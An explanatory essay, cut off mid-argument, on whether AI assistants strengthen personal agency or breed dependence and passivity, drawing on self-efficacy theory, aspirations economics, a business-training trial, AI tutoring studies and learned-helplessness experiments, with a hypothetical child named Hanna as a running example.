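# Does AI Widen Personal Agency Across a Lifetime, or Foster Dependence and Passivity?

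## What personal agency is and how AI could raise or lower it

Personal agency is a person's capacity to form their own goals and act on them effectively. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and write text or program code on request, now offer cheap help with almost any goal. Researchers disagree about how this help affects agency over a lifetime. Some expect people to attempt and achieve more, while others expect them to lose skills and the habit of trying.

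A hypothetical eight-year-old, Hanna, wants to build a computer game in which a fox digs tunnels, but nobody in her family can program. An AI assistant could write the few lines of code that make the fox move, and she could then change its speed, break something, ask why it broke and try again. By the end of the month she would have an ugly game that she partly understands. She could instead type a single request for a fox game, play the result for an afternoon and ask for a different one.

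If Hanna keeps tinkering, by 18 she has finished a dozen projects, has some sense of where the assistant goes wrong, and applies for a computer science course she would otherwise never have considered. If she keeps making one-line requests instead, she may have more games at 18, and better-looking ones, but she cannot write a working program in an exam room without the assistant, and she concludes that she is no good at programming.

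At 40, her livelihood is at stake. She wants to leave her job and open a small studio, and the assistant can do the accounts, draft the contracts and produce artwork she could not afford to commission. With that help, she might open the studio. Or she may have grown so used to following the assistant's suggestions that she drops the plan the first time it has none to offer. Her earlier habits don't settle which will happen, because even a passive child can become a stubborn adult.

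AI could raise some parts of agency while lowering others. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities rather than a single definition. Each capacity comes in degrees: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. On this account, the eight-year-old who types one request still has a goal, but she has handed over the planning and most of the learning. The learning matters because, as Chai and Railton argue, every action is also an experiment, and an unexpected result can correct the agent's picture of the world. An assistant that prevents every mistake would remove some of those corrections.

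Ambition is the size and difficulty of the goals a person sets and keeps pursuing. Persistence is continuing to try when a task is hard, and researchers often measure it by how rarely people skip a problem or quit. Felt agency is how capable and in control a person feels, which may differ from what they can do. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users and treated this feeling as a sense of capacity broader than the feeling of directly controlling an action and its consequences. They caution that the feeling can grow without any new skill or material benefit, as it may for Hanna at 18, with her folder full of impressive games.

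Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. People do this all the time. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the example of setting a smartphone reminder for an appointment. Offloading becomes dependence when the person functions worse without the tool or will not try without it. Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Failing to acquire skills is the bigger worry for a child, who has few to lose yet. But offloading alone does not prove dependence or deskilling. Hanna, for example, could leave all the drawing to the assistant and spend the hours she saves learning to code.

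### Where people get the belief that they can do something

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a given kind of task. The standard account comes from the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977), and people on both sides of the AI question can appeal to it. Bandura distinguished this belief from the belief that success would bring a desired result. Hanna may be sure that a good game would impress her friends but doubt that she could make one, in which case she probably won't start. In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy affects whether people begin, how much effort they put in and how long they keep going when things go badly. He also thought that confidence achieves little without the skill or an incentive to use it.

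People draw the belief from four kinds of information. They notice their own successes and failures, which psychologists now call mastery experience. They watch others succeed. They hear from other people that they can do it. And they interpret their own bodily state, for instance by taking a racing heart as a sign that they can't cope. Bandura held that mastery experience counts most, because it rests on what the person has done. Repeated failure lowers self-efficacy, especially early on, though overcoming a setback through effort can make someone more persistent. The effect of encouragement is fragile when no accomplishment supports it. On this account, an assistant that helps Hanna get the fox to dig does much more for her self-efficacy than one that tells her she is talented.

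Much of the early evidence on self-efficacy came from treating phobias. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) reported experiments with people who had a severe fear of snakes. Guided practice with snakes raised their self-efficacy more than watching someone else or imagining success did. The meta-analysis *Unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self-efficacy* also found that people's own accomplishments were the dominant influence in every subsample. The other three sources in Bandura's theory predicted little once accomplishments were taken into account. Still, the four sources together explained only 22 percent of the variation in self-efficacy in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 37 percent in other fields, so much of what makes people confident lies outside the theory.

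People who succeed with AI's help may credit the AI rather than themselves. Bandura argued that a success builds self-efficacy when people credit their own skill, and builds less when they credit special external aids. The more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to credit them. On its own, this argument supports the view that AI breeds passivity.

But Bandura rejected the conclusion that people must work unaided to become convinced of their own competence. Therapists using his preferred method gave a great deal of help at first, performing feared tasks alongside the client and arranging them in easy steps. They then withdrew the help and had the client act alone in varied settings. Educators call this scaffolding, meaning help that leaves part of the work to the learner and decreases as their skill grows. Bandura also expected succeeding with little effort to raise self-efficacy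 more than succeeding at the same task through hard work, provided the person credited the success to ability. Succeeding at an easy task, though, teaches people nothing new about themselves. So the damage AI does to self-efficacy depends less on how much effort it saves than on whether the task was a real challenge and whether the person thinks they were the one who met it.

A small experiment on AI and writing only partly fits Bandura's theory. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Korean undergraduates write argumentative essays with different kinds of AI support. Confidence in their writing rose among students who got help with ideas and fell among those who got help with sentences. Students who had AI support throughout reported high, steady confidence, but also showed signs of feeling less ownership of the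 text. Bandura's reasoning about credit would predict low confidence in that last group. The results come from a pilot study and are exploratory, so they do not refute the theory, but they do suggest that the total amount of help will not predict its effect.

Bandura also described how low self-efficacy reinforces itself. People often let someone more powerful act for them, which he called proxy control, because exercising control themselves takes work and carries risk. Those who doubt their abilities are quickest to accept proxy control, so they get fewer chances to build the skills they lack, and their doubts become justified. Bandura had human proxies in mind, but an AI assistant that is always available could plausibly serve as one.

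His theory also allows for a different way of giving up. A person may be confident in their ability and stop anyway because they expect their efforts to make no difference. More practice will not help such a person; their surroundings have to change. If Hanna at 40 abandons her studio because the market is flooded with free games, her self-efficacy may still be high. A closely related idea is learned helplessness, the passivity that follows experience of events one's actions could not affect.

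### What to count

People mix up three things when they argue about AI and agency: what a person achieves with AI, what they can do without it, and what they choose to attempt.

Before chatbots existed, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished in *Partners in Cognition* between effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, and effects *of* it, which stay with the person afterwards. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between performance and learning, and complain that researchers studying AI in education keep confusing the two. A student who crams the night before a test, for example, may perform well and remember nothing a month later. Neither distinction covers what people choose to attempt, which involves their ambition and persistence.

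The choice of quantity matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if Hanna had never used AI, she would start 10 projects in a decade of her adult life and complete one in five.

| Hanna's situation (invented figures) | Projects attempted per decade | Success rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used AI | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Uses AI | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Used AI, then lost it | 6 | 15% | 0.9 |

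With AI she attempts twice as much, succeeds twice as often and completes four times as many projects. AI has expanded what she achieves, but it has also weakened her, because without it she now completes fewer than half as many projects as she would have if she had never used it. Most of that loss comes from making fewer attempts, because six attempts at the old success rate would give 1.2 projects, whereas ten attempts at the reduced rate would give 1.5.

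Whether relying on AI leaves Hanna worse off depends partly on how often she has to do without it. If her figures change as soon as she loses or regains access, she completes more projects than she would have without AI as long as she has it for more than about 15 percent of the decade. A critic working from this table would have to expect long interruptions, or hold that being able to act alone is valuable in itself. The second position is reasonable, since agency is a capacity and the last column measures only results. The critic could also dispute the numbers. If AI doubled her success rate but made her so passive that she attempted only four projects, she would complete 1.6, fewer than if she had never used it, even though she never lost access. The table also counts all projects equally, so it would not show whether Hanna had completed eight trivial games and never started the one she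 dreamed about.

### How to read the studies

A survey can show that two things are correlated, but usually not whether one caused the other. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) cites Margulieux and colleagues, who observed that beginning programmers who used AI more often and earlier in a task had lower self-efficacy. AI may have undermined their confidence, students who already doubted themselves may have turned to it sooner, or poor preparation may have led to both low confidence and heavier AI use.

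A randomized trial removes most of this ambiguity. Researchers assign the AI at random, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a later difference too large to be chance comes from the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured a version of all three quantities in such trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first trial, adults worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning, while the other group worked alone throughout. The researchers recorded how many problems people solved with the AI, how many they solved after losing it, and how many they skipped. The session lasted about 13 minutes, and skipping a fraction problem is only a very small-scale proxy for giving up on an ambition.

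On the final three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent on average and the comparison group 74 percent, a difference of about half a problem. To compare such a gap with results on other tests, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The SD here was about 38 percentage points, so the 17-point gap is roughly 0.45 SD. If scores followed a bell curve, an average member of the AI group would rank about 33rd from the bottom among 100 people who had never had the AI. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a small loss that builds up over years could matter more than a large one that fades within days.

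Liu and colleagues' randomized trial may have exaggerated the gap between its groups. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI assistant could have helped weak solvers in its group meet that cutoff, leaving the groups unbalanced. When they repeated the experiment and screened everyone before any AI help, the gap shrank to 0.20 SD. They also found that people who asked the AI for direct answers later did worse than people who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as a survey, as the researchers acknowledge.

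A large effect also means little unless we know what the researchers measured. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies, which estimated that ChatGPT and similar tools raised academic performance by about 0.7 standard deviations. They think this figure mostly reflects success on the task at hand. For Hanna, a result like this would be evidence about the games she makes with AI, but not about what she could make alone.

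### Four answers

The most hopeful view is that AI expands agency, because easy access to skill, knowledge and encouragement keeps people working at goals they would otherwise have dropped. The opposing view is that AI erodes agency, because constant help removes the experiences through which people become competent and learn to persist. Others think the effect depends on what society rewards, since even capable people stop striving when nobody needs, admires or pays for the result. Still others think it depends on how AI is designed and used, so the same model could strengthen one person's agency and weaken another's by leaving them different parts of the work.

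## The case that AI can sustain ambition from childhood onward

The best-known advocates of the hopeful view build AI or invest in it. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that every child would grow up with an AI tutor and that adults would have an AI assistant throughout their lives. He wrote that the tutor would be "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" (quoted in Prakash, 2023).

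In *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, Fidji Simo (2025) paid more attention to what holds people back. She wrote the memo a few weeks before joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as chief executive of applications. She thinks people need knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support to shape their own lives, and that many who have access and opportunity still stall because of "self-doubt, isolation, and burnout". She credits a business coach with transforming her career and wants everyone to have one in their pocket. She also warns that new technology can concentrate power among people who already have money and connections.

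Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has made personal ambition his main selling point for AI. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, he imagined everyone having an AI more capable than any human, which would help them "grow to become the person you aspire to be". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he described an agent that would work on a person's goals around the clock and a tutor with expert knowledge of every subject. People could also start businesses without raising money or hiring a team. Zuckerberg expects more companies with fewer people in each, and eventually more jobs overall. He argues that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and cites outsiders such as the Wright brothers.

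Those brothers managed without AI. The hopeful view is about people who might have done something comparable but never started, or who started and stopped.

### How ambitions shrink

A child cannot aim at work she has never heard of. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and showed how much this could matter. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and the gap persisted among children with similar early maths scores. Children who grew up around inventors in one field of technology were more likely to patent in that field, and those whose families moved to an inventive area early on were more likely to become inventors.

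An assistant could bring some of this exposure to a town with no inventors. If Hanna at 12 asks why water in games looks real, it can tell her that people earn a living by simulating water, explain what they studied and suggest a small piece of the problem to try that evening. But Bell and colleagues also found that girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who invented in it, while growing up near male inventors had no such effect. Girls and boys in the same town presumably had access to much the same information, so knowing or seeing a particular kind of person seems to have mattered. An assistant can describe a woman who simulates water, but the description may not have the same effect as living near her.

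A child with an idea then needs the skill to carry it out. Learning to program used to take months of exercises before anything interesting appeared on the screen, and many children gave up before then. With an assistant, Hanna gets her digging fox on the first day and can learn how the code works when she wants to change something. Simo describes something similar in her painting. She uses AI to produce images she cannot yet paint, and she says seeing them on a screen helps her get them onto canvas. The hopeful view depends on people going on to do the work themselves, as Simo does.

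Lack of money stops many adults from pursuing their ambitions. Simo puts the average cost of starting a small business in the United States at about $30,000. An AI assistant could save Hanna much of the cost of her games studio, but it would save a baker far less, since it cannot supply an oven or pay the rent. Lack of time is another obstacle. By Simo's figures, the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work and errands. Software can plan meals and order food, but it cannot do the cooking.

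Self-doubt and the lack of a mentor often go together, since a good mentor notices when someone is about to quit for a bad reason. Simo observes that even people with a therapist or coach often see them for an hour a week or less, while an AI coach is available all day. That helps when someone gets discouraged at eleven at night. Bandura argued that accomplishments build confidence better than praise does, so the coach would do best to find a part of the project that Hanna can finish before bed.

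Rich people already buy most of this help, which is one of the better arguments for the hopeful view. When Simo developed a poorly understood chronic illness, she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics, and she eventually founded a research institute. The help did not make her passive. But she already had a successful career and plenty of evidence that she could do difficult things. A discouraged 14-year-old might use the same tutor to get through homework and learn very little biology.

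### Why low ambitions can confirm themselves

Economists have a theory of how these obstacles, which the executives treat as separate problems, compound. *Poverty and aspirations failure* (Dalton, Ghosal and Mani, 2016) defines "aspirations failure" as aiming lower than one could achieve. People with low goals make less effort and get poorer results, and then lower their goals to match. Dalton and colleagues assume that rich and poor people alike treat their goals as fixed and overlook how today's effort will shape their later goals. This mistake harms poor people more because the same effort brings them less.

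In the model, a person starts with wealth *h*₀ and chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. Their final wealth is *h* = (1 + *e*)*h*₀, so full effort doubles what they started with. Their satisfaction is

*b*(*h*) + *v*((*h* − *g*)/*h*) − *c*(*e*),

where *b* is the benefit of the final wealth, *c* is the cost of the effort, and *v* is the pleasure or disappointment of finishing above or below the goal *g*. The person takes *g* as given when deciding how hard to work. A goal is stable only if it equals the result it leads to, and there can be more than one stable goal.

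An example with invented numbers shows how that happens. Suppose that Hanna, at 40, can either stay where she is, which is worth 10 points of satisfaction to her, or work hard and double her wealth, which is worth 15 points minus 4 for the effort. She would lose 4 points to disappointment if she fell short of a high goal, and 2 points if she greatly overshot a low one, perhaps because so much success would unsettle a life she had planned around having less.

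| Hanna's goal (invented figures) | If she works hard | If she does not | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double her wealth | 15 − 4 = 11 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Work hard |
| Stay where she is | 15 − 4 − 2 = 9 | 10 | Stay put |

She will meet whichever goal she sets, although the high one leaves her a point better off. If she had started with half the wealth, staying put might be worth 6.7 points and doubling her wealth 10. The gain of 3.3 would be too small to justify the effort, so encouraging her to aim higher would make her worse off. Dalton and colleagues conclude that only more initial wealth will get people out of that position.

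An assistant could free the better-off Hanna either by persuading her to aim higher or by making the work easier. If the effort subtracted only 2 points, working hard would give her 11 points even with the low goal, more than staying put would, and her goal would then rise to match her success. The poorer Hanna would need both kinds of help. Easier work would make doubling her wealth worthwhile, but with a low goal she would still stay put, because working hard would give her 6 points and staying put 6.7. This fits a broader conclusion of Dalton and colleagues, who expect material help for very poor people to work best when it also raises their aspirations.

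The case for raising ambition without changing anything else depends on the assumption that greatly exceeding a low goal feels bad. This is questionable, since most people probably enjoy doing better than they expected. Dalton and colleagues show that if even the largest overshoot feels good, nobody is stuck at a low goal that they would be better off leaving, and higher aspirations have to come with more wealth. Making the work easier helps whether or not the assumption holds, so an assistant's practical help supports the hopeful view better than its encouragement does.

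Results that take little effort can also weaken the reason to try. If the assistant gave Hanna a result worth 13 points for no effort at all, working hard would add 2 points, but the effort would subtract 4. She would stop working hard unless falling short of her old goal bothered her a lot. She would be better off than before but less ambitious, and the model leaves out what she might have learned from the work.

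Dalton and colleagues also cite field evidence that opportunity alone is often not enough. In West Bengal, 35.6 percent of very poor households declined a programme of assets and training that clearly benefited those that joined, though rumours about the programme and lack of time explain some of the refusals. Elsewhere in India, girls who saw women lead their local governments raised their aspirations and got further in school, even though the resources for their education did not change. Results were less encouraging in Ethiopia, where researchers invited randomly chosen villagers to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business. Six months later, only viewers who had started with above-median assets or aspirations had increased either. If AI inspires people in the same way, it will do least for people with few assets and low aspirations.

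### Goals that are too far away

Higher goals do not always produce more effort. Genicot and Ray (2017), in *Aspirations and inequality*, model parents who spend part of their income on themselves and invest the rest in their child's future. The parents get an extra reward if the child's wealth passes a threshold, their aspiration. When the threshold is a little above what they would have reached anyway, they invest more to cross it. When it is far above, crossing it would take too great a sacrifice, so they invest as if the reward did not exist. Genicot and Ray cite a psychology experiment with a similar pattern, in which people scored lower on trivia questions after listing ways they resembled Einstein, and higher after listing the differences.

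A good tutor can keep the next goal within reach. For Hanna at eight, that might mean making the fox jump and leaving the multiplayer version for another year. An assistant can do this for each child, which is hard for a teacher with thirty pupils. But an assistant that tells every beginner they can build anything may set the goal so high that Genicot and Ray would expect people to give up. Hanna will also see other people's AI-made games, many far better than her own.

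In Genicot and Ray's theory, people form their aspirations partly from the incomes they see around them, and may look mainly at people who seem similar to themselves. A person's aspirations can therefore rise because everyone else has become richer, even if their own life hasn't changed. If assistants help other people more than they help Hanna, she could become discouraged without having lost anything. Zuckerberg promises free access for billions, but he also plans to auction additional computing power, and richer families could buy more of it.

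Survey data give the theory some support. *Aspirations Failure and Formation in Rural Nepal* found that people's aspirations and their investment in the future were related in the way the theory predicts. Such data don't show whether higher aspirations led people to invest or good prospects led them both to aspire higher and to invest.

### Teaching initiative at 41

AI can widen agency across a whole lifetime only if ambition can still change in middle age. The best evidence that it can comes from a trial that didn't use AI. *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,500 owners of small informal businesses in Lomé, the capital of Togo. The owners were 41 years old on average and had nine years of schooling, and half earned less than about $84 a month in profit.

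Campos and colleagues randomly assigned 500 business owners to a conventional course, 500 to a course in personal initiative and 500 to no training. The conventional course covered accounting, marketing, staff management and how to register a business. The initiative course taught people to start things without being told, look for new opportunities, set goals, plan, seek feedback and get past obstacles. Both courses had 36 hours of classes over four weeks, and then a trainer visited each business for three hours a month for four months. The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over about two and a half years.

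Owners in the initiative group earned 30 percent more profit than the untrained group, or about $60 a month. The conventional course raised profits by an estimated 11 percent, which could have been chance. Both averages include the roughly 16 percent of invited owners who never attended. The initiative course cost $756 per person invited, which the added profit covered in about a year. It did not make businesses more likely to survive, and its effect on sales was less certain than its effect on profits. Still, a few months of training changed how people in their forties ran their businesses, and the change lasted through the final survey.

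Chatbots are very good at explaining what the conventional course taught, such as how to keep accounts or price a product. But owners in both groups adopted about the same number of additional good business practices, so this knowledge does not explain why the initiative group earned more. The initiative course raised a measure of personal initiative by almost twice as much as the conventional course did. Its graduates also introduced more new products, which were more often their own ideas and less often copied from a neighbour. An assistant that only answers questions looks like the conventional course. One that gave every tailor in Lomé the same idea for a new product might even undo some of the originality that the initiative course encouraged.

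Simo's list is consistent with this, since it includes support as well as knowledge. An AI coach could in principle follow the initiative curriculum, ask an owner each week what she had tried and help her plan around a setback, for far less than $756. The Togo trial does not show whether owners would respond to software as they did to a trainer who came to the shop. Trials of AI advice to entrepreneurs address that question more directly. The owners had also applied to a government project and already scored 4.2 out of 5 on personal initiative before the training, so the sample probably included few people who had given up.

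### Two daughters

The executives' most vivid evidence is about their own children. Simo writes that her nine-year-old daughter decided to become a children's birthday party planner, built a working website with AI in one weekend and began taking on "clients". Her parents stepped in only when she was about to order confetti cannons. Zuckerberg writes that his eight-year-old daughter codes her own ideas and, in an evening, makes videos that would once have taken him months, if he could have made them at all. She and her father are now designing a robot.

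Both stories are probably true, and they show that a young child can now produce things that were recently out of reach. But they are weak evidence about ambition over a lifetime. Both girls grow up in very rich families with a parent at the top of the technology industry, so they already have the exposure that Bell and colleagues found to be very unequally distributed. Nobody knows what the girls would have attempted without AI. The stories also don't include whether either girl could do more on her own afterwards, or whether the party business lasted beyond that month.

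The people telling these stories also stand to profit from AI. OpenAI and Meta both want families to use their assistants, and Fortune (2023) noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compared the Meta essay with the company's record. In September 2025, American regulators began examining how seven firms, including Meta, protect children who treat chatbots as companions, and in January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. This is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

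Sherry Turkle, who founded an institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how people relate to technology, told Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg was bringing AI into his family's most intimate moments. She asked what it did there that a loving father could not or would not want to do. Her question is hard to answer in Zuckerberg's kitchen, where the assistant plans recipes for father and daughter to bake. It is easier to answer in a home where no adult can program, or where the only parent works nights. Neither executive tells a story about a child in a home like that, although the hopeful view is most persuasive for such children.

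### Do AI tutors teach twice as much as human ones?

One claim in Simo's memo can be checked against other evidence. She writes that people learn twice as much from an AI tutor as from a human tutor, and that the AI tutor's advantage over a traditional classroom is even larger. A trial that the Harvard physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and his colleagues ran in autumn 2023 had a similar result. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that fewer than 200 undergraduates took part. Half learned a topic in class while the others learned it in their dormitories from an AI tutor, and the groups swapped for a second topic a week later. Brief tests before and after each lesson showed that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time.

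However, the study compared the AI with a class in which students solved problems together and received feedback from the lecturer, a method called active learning. The AI therefore beat something better than an ordinary lecture, but the result does not support a claim about private human tutors, because no student in the class had one. Kestin himself thought that AI was better suited to introducing new material than to tutoring in the usual sense, because a human tutor knows more about the student and can judge which explanation will work. He was judging the AI of the time. Zuckerberg's proposed agent would know a great deal about its user, but only if the user let it watch them.

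Some studies of surgical training compare AI tutoring directly with teaching by human experts. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) pools four studies with 268 participants. Those taught by an AI system scored 0.20 points higher on a standard rating of surgical technique than those taught by experts, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.39. The reviewers called the gain small and rated the certainty of the evidence low. A second review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, includes one trial in which AI-taught students performed better than those with a human tutor and a larger one with no significant difference.

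An AI tutor that roughly matches an expert on a simulator would be very valuable to a country with too few surgeons to teach, but it would still fall well short of Simo's claim. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial of simulated brain-tumour surgery, 22 of the 23 students in the AI group said they would prefer to learn from both the AI and an expert.

The Harvard tutor also differed from an ordinary chatbot. Kestin's team gave it the correct solutions in advance and instructed it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try before it explained. The students used it in scheduled sessions that staff supervised over Zoom. The results can therefore show how much people learn once they sit down with a good tutor, but not whether they would have opened it unprompted or gone on to a harder problem afterward.

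## The case that AI teaches people to stop trying

A student can learn a lot from an AI tutor and still become less willing to face the next problem alone. People who think AI erodes agency expect this to happen through a loop. People normally learn that effort works by struggling with something and eventually managing it. An assistant that answers at once removes both the struggle and the evidence that effort works. People then try less and ask sooner, so they get less practice, and the next problem really is harder to do alone.

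In two of three trials, Liu and colleagues found that people skipped more problems after losing AI help. They suggest two ways this could start. First, people judge how long a task should take by what they are used to. If an assistant finishes in seconds, doing the same work alone feels slow and laborious, though it is no harder than before. Each use of AI shifts the standard a little and makes the next use more tempting. Second, people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they can't judge when it is worth carrying on. A good human mentor would notice by the third or fourth request that the student was only learning to ask for help, and would hold back. Current assistants rarely do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the effect builds up or fades.

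Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students at a Canadian university through a semester-long team project. Some said that under deadline pressure, and often with unfamiliar programming tools, they let AI make decisions they could not check. They ended up with programs they did not understand, so they needed AI even more to change them. They spoke of shame, frustration and feeling distant from their own work.

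Others broke out of the cycle before the semester ended. One team had "vibe coded to its most extreme level", accepting whatever the AI wrote, until its project failed badly just before the first deadline. The whole team then spent three hours watching videos about its software framework, decided that AI handled the framework poorly, and began to use AI sparingly. Their teachers had also relaxed the deadlines and given a class on working with AI, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The study had no comparison group and relied on students' own accounts, so it can't show how common either experience is.

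### The dogs that did not jump

The obvious psychological term for giving up in this way is learned helplessness, which comes from experiments on dogs. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman ran the best-known one in 1967 and describe it in *Learned Helplessness* (1976). They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their nose. Each dog in the second group received exactly the same shocks as a paired dog in the first, but its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

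A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments, where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Dogs in the first and third groups soon jumped readily, but six of the eight dogs in the second group never escaped. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference between them.

Maier and Seligman defined control with two probabilities. An animal has control over an outcome if there is some act for which

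*P*(outcome | act) ≠ *P*(outcome | no act).

In words, doing the act changes the chance of the outcome. For the dogs in the second group, the outcome was equally likely whatever they did. Maier and Seligman thought the dogs learned this and expected the same in the new box, so they had little reason to try. The expectation also seemed to make it harder for them to recognise success. About a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shocks jumped the barrier once and escaped, but then went back to sitting through the shocks.

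Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, found a similar pattern in 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone by pushing a button, a second group had a button that did nothing, and a third group went straight to the test. In the test, students could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side. The second group failed on more than half of the trials, compared with 13 percent for the first group and 11 percent for the third. The second group had also heard more noise before the test, about 5 seconds per trial compared with 1.4 for the first group, although both groups rated it as equally unpleasant. Hiroto told half of the students that the test depended on skill and half that it was guesswork. Those told it was guesswork responded more slowly, whichever group they came from.

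Lack of control doesn't always make people or animals passive. About a third of the roughly 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 later escaped normally. Roth and Bootzin (1974), in *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, gave undergraduates random feedback on a series of problems and expected them to become helpless. Instead, these students made more attempts to control an unpleasant event afterwards than the comparison group did. The experiment had only 28 students, but it suggests that people sometimes respond to a loss of control by trying to regain it.

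### How people explain a failure

The original theory of learned helplessness could not explain why one person gives up on a single task and another gives up on nearly everything. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that the difference depends on how people explain their lack of control. They may blame themselves or something that would have stopped anyone like them. They may expect the cause to last or to pass soon, and to affect many parts of their lives or only one.

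Suppose Hanna, at 18, fails the programming exam she has to sit without her AI assistant. If she decides she is stupid, she is blaming something personal, lasting and general, and she may stop trying in other subjects too. The actual reason is that she has never practised without the assistant. If she recognises this, she still attributes the failure to herself, but to something narrow that she can do something about.

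AI could lead people to blame themselves for failing by making hard things look easy. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students attempted unsolvable problems. Students who were told that the problems were getting easier did worse on a later task than those who were told they were getting harder, presumably because the second group could blame the problems. A person who has watched an assistant write a program in seconds may likewise conclude that programming is easy, and that anyone who struggles with it lacks ability.

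Abramson and colleagues also argue that failure lowers self-esteem when people believe that others like them would have succeeded. A schoolchild need not feel bad about failing at mathematics that only professionals can do. So an AI that programs better than Hanna should hurt her self-esteem only if she thinks it is fair to compare herself with it. Cassee and colleagues suspect that some of their students made this comparison, because the students felt less competent beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did.

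People who blame something other than themselves for a failure may still stop trying. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed students performed much better once they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. But Abramson and colleagues report that students who were not depressed did badly after unsolvable problems whichever explanation they gave. This fits their theory that people lose the motivation to act whenever they expect to have no control, and that the explanation they give affects how they feel about themselves and how far the helplessness spreads.

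### Passivity comes first

Research on rats' brains led Maier and Seligman to reverse their original theory in 2016, as *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains. Prolonged shock strongly excites certain brainstem cells that release serotonin, and their activity makes the rat passive later. The signals that excite these cells are equally strong whether or not the rat can stop the shock. If it can, part of the prefrontal cortex detects that the rat's action brings relief and quiets the brainstem cells. On this theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and an animal has to learn that it has control.

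The researchers tested this by giving rats a wheel they could turn to stop shocks to their tails. When the researchers silenced the prefrontal region, male rats still turned the wheel normally but later behaved as if they had never had control. When they activated the same region in rats whose wheel did nothing, those rats later escaped normally.

Results from female rats complicate the theory. They turned the wheel as efficiently as males, but having control did not protect them. They seemed to use a brain system for habits, which does not track whether an action causes a result. When the researchers used a drug to shift them to the system that does track this, control protected them too. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way.

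### Does using AI resemble any of this?

Ordinary use of AI looks very different from an inescapable shock, because users ask for something and usually get it. The closest match is an assistant that doesn't respond to correction. In *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (UXmatters, 2026), Victor Yocco, who studies how people use business software, describes workers who corrected an AI tool several times, saw it repeat the same recommendation and stopped correcting it. They went on approving its output, so they looked like satisfied customers in the company's figures. These are a practitioner's observations without any data, but they do describe a bad outcome that the workers' actions didn't change.

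Good outcomes that arrive whatever a person does are a harder case. The original theory predicted that animals would also become passive if they were given food regardless of what they did, and some evidence supports this. Pigeons fed this way were slower to learn to peck a key than pigeons that had worked for their food. Critics objected that the first group might have got used to standing by the feeder. A later experiment addressed part of this objection and found the same effect, which was stronger when the birds had to press a pedal three times for each reward.

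Abramson and colleagues cite several human experiments with similar results and one with conflicting results. In their example, a person who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund may become passive about the money but won't be sad about it. They also cite evidence that people find it harder to notice their lack of control when they are winning. If AI has this effect, its users would be unlikely to complain. But the revised theory gives no obvious reason to expect this effect, because the brain response it describes begins with something unpleasant.

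Unlike the beneficiary of a trust fund, a person using AI has to ask for things, and this difference matters under Maier and Seligman's definition. Suppose Hanna, at eight, wants a working fox game by bedtime.

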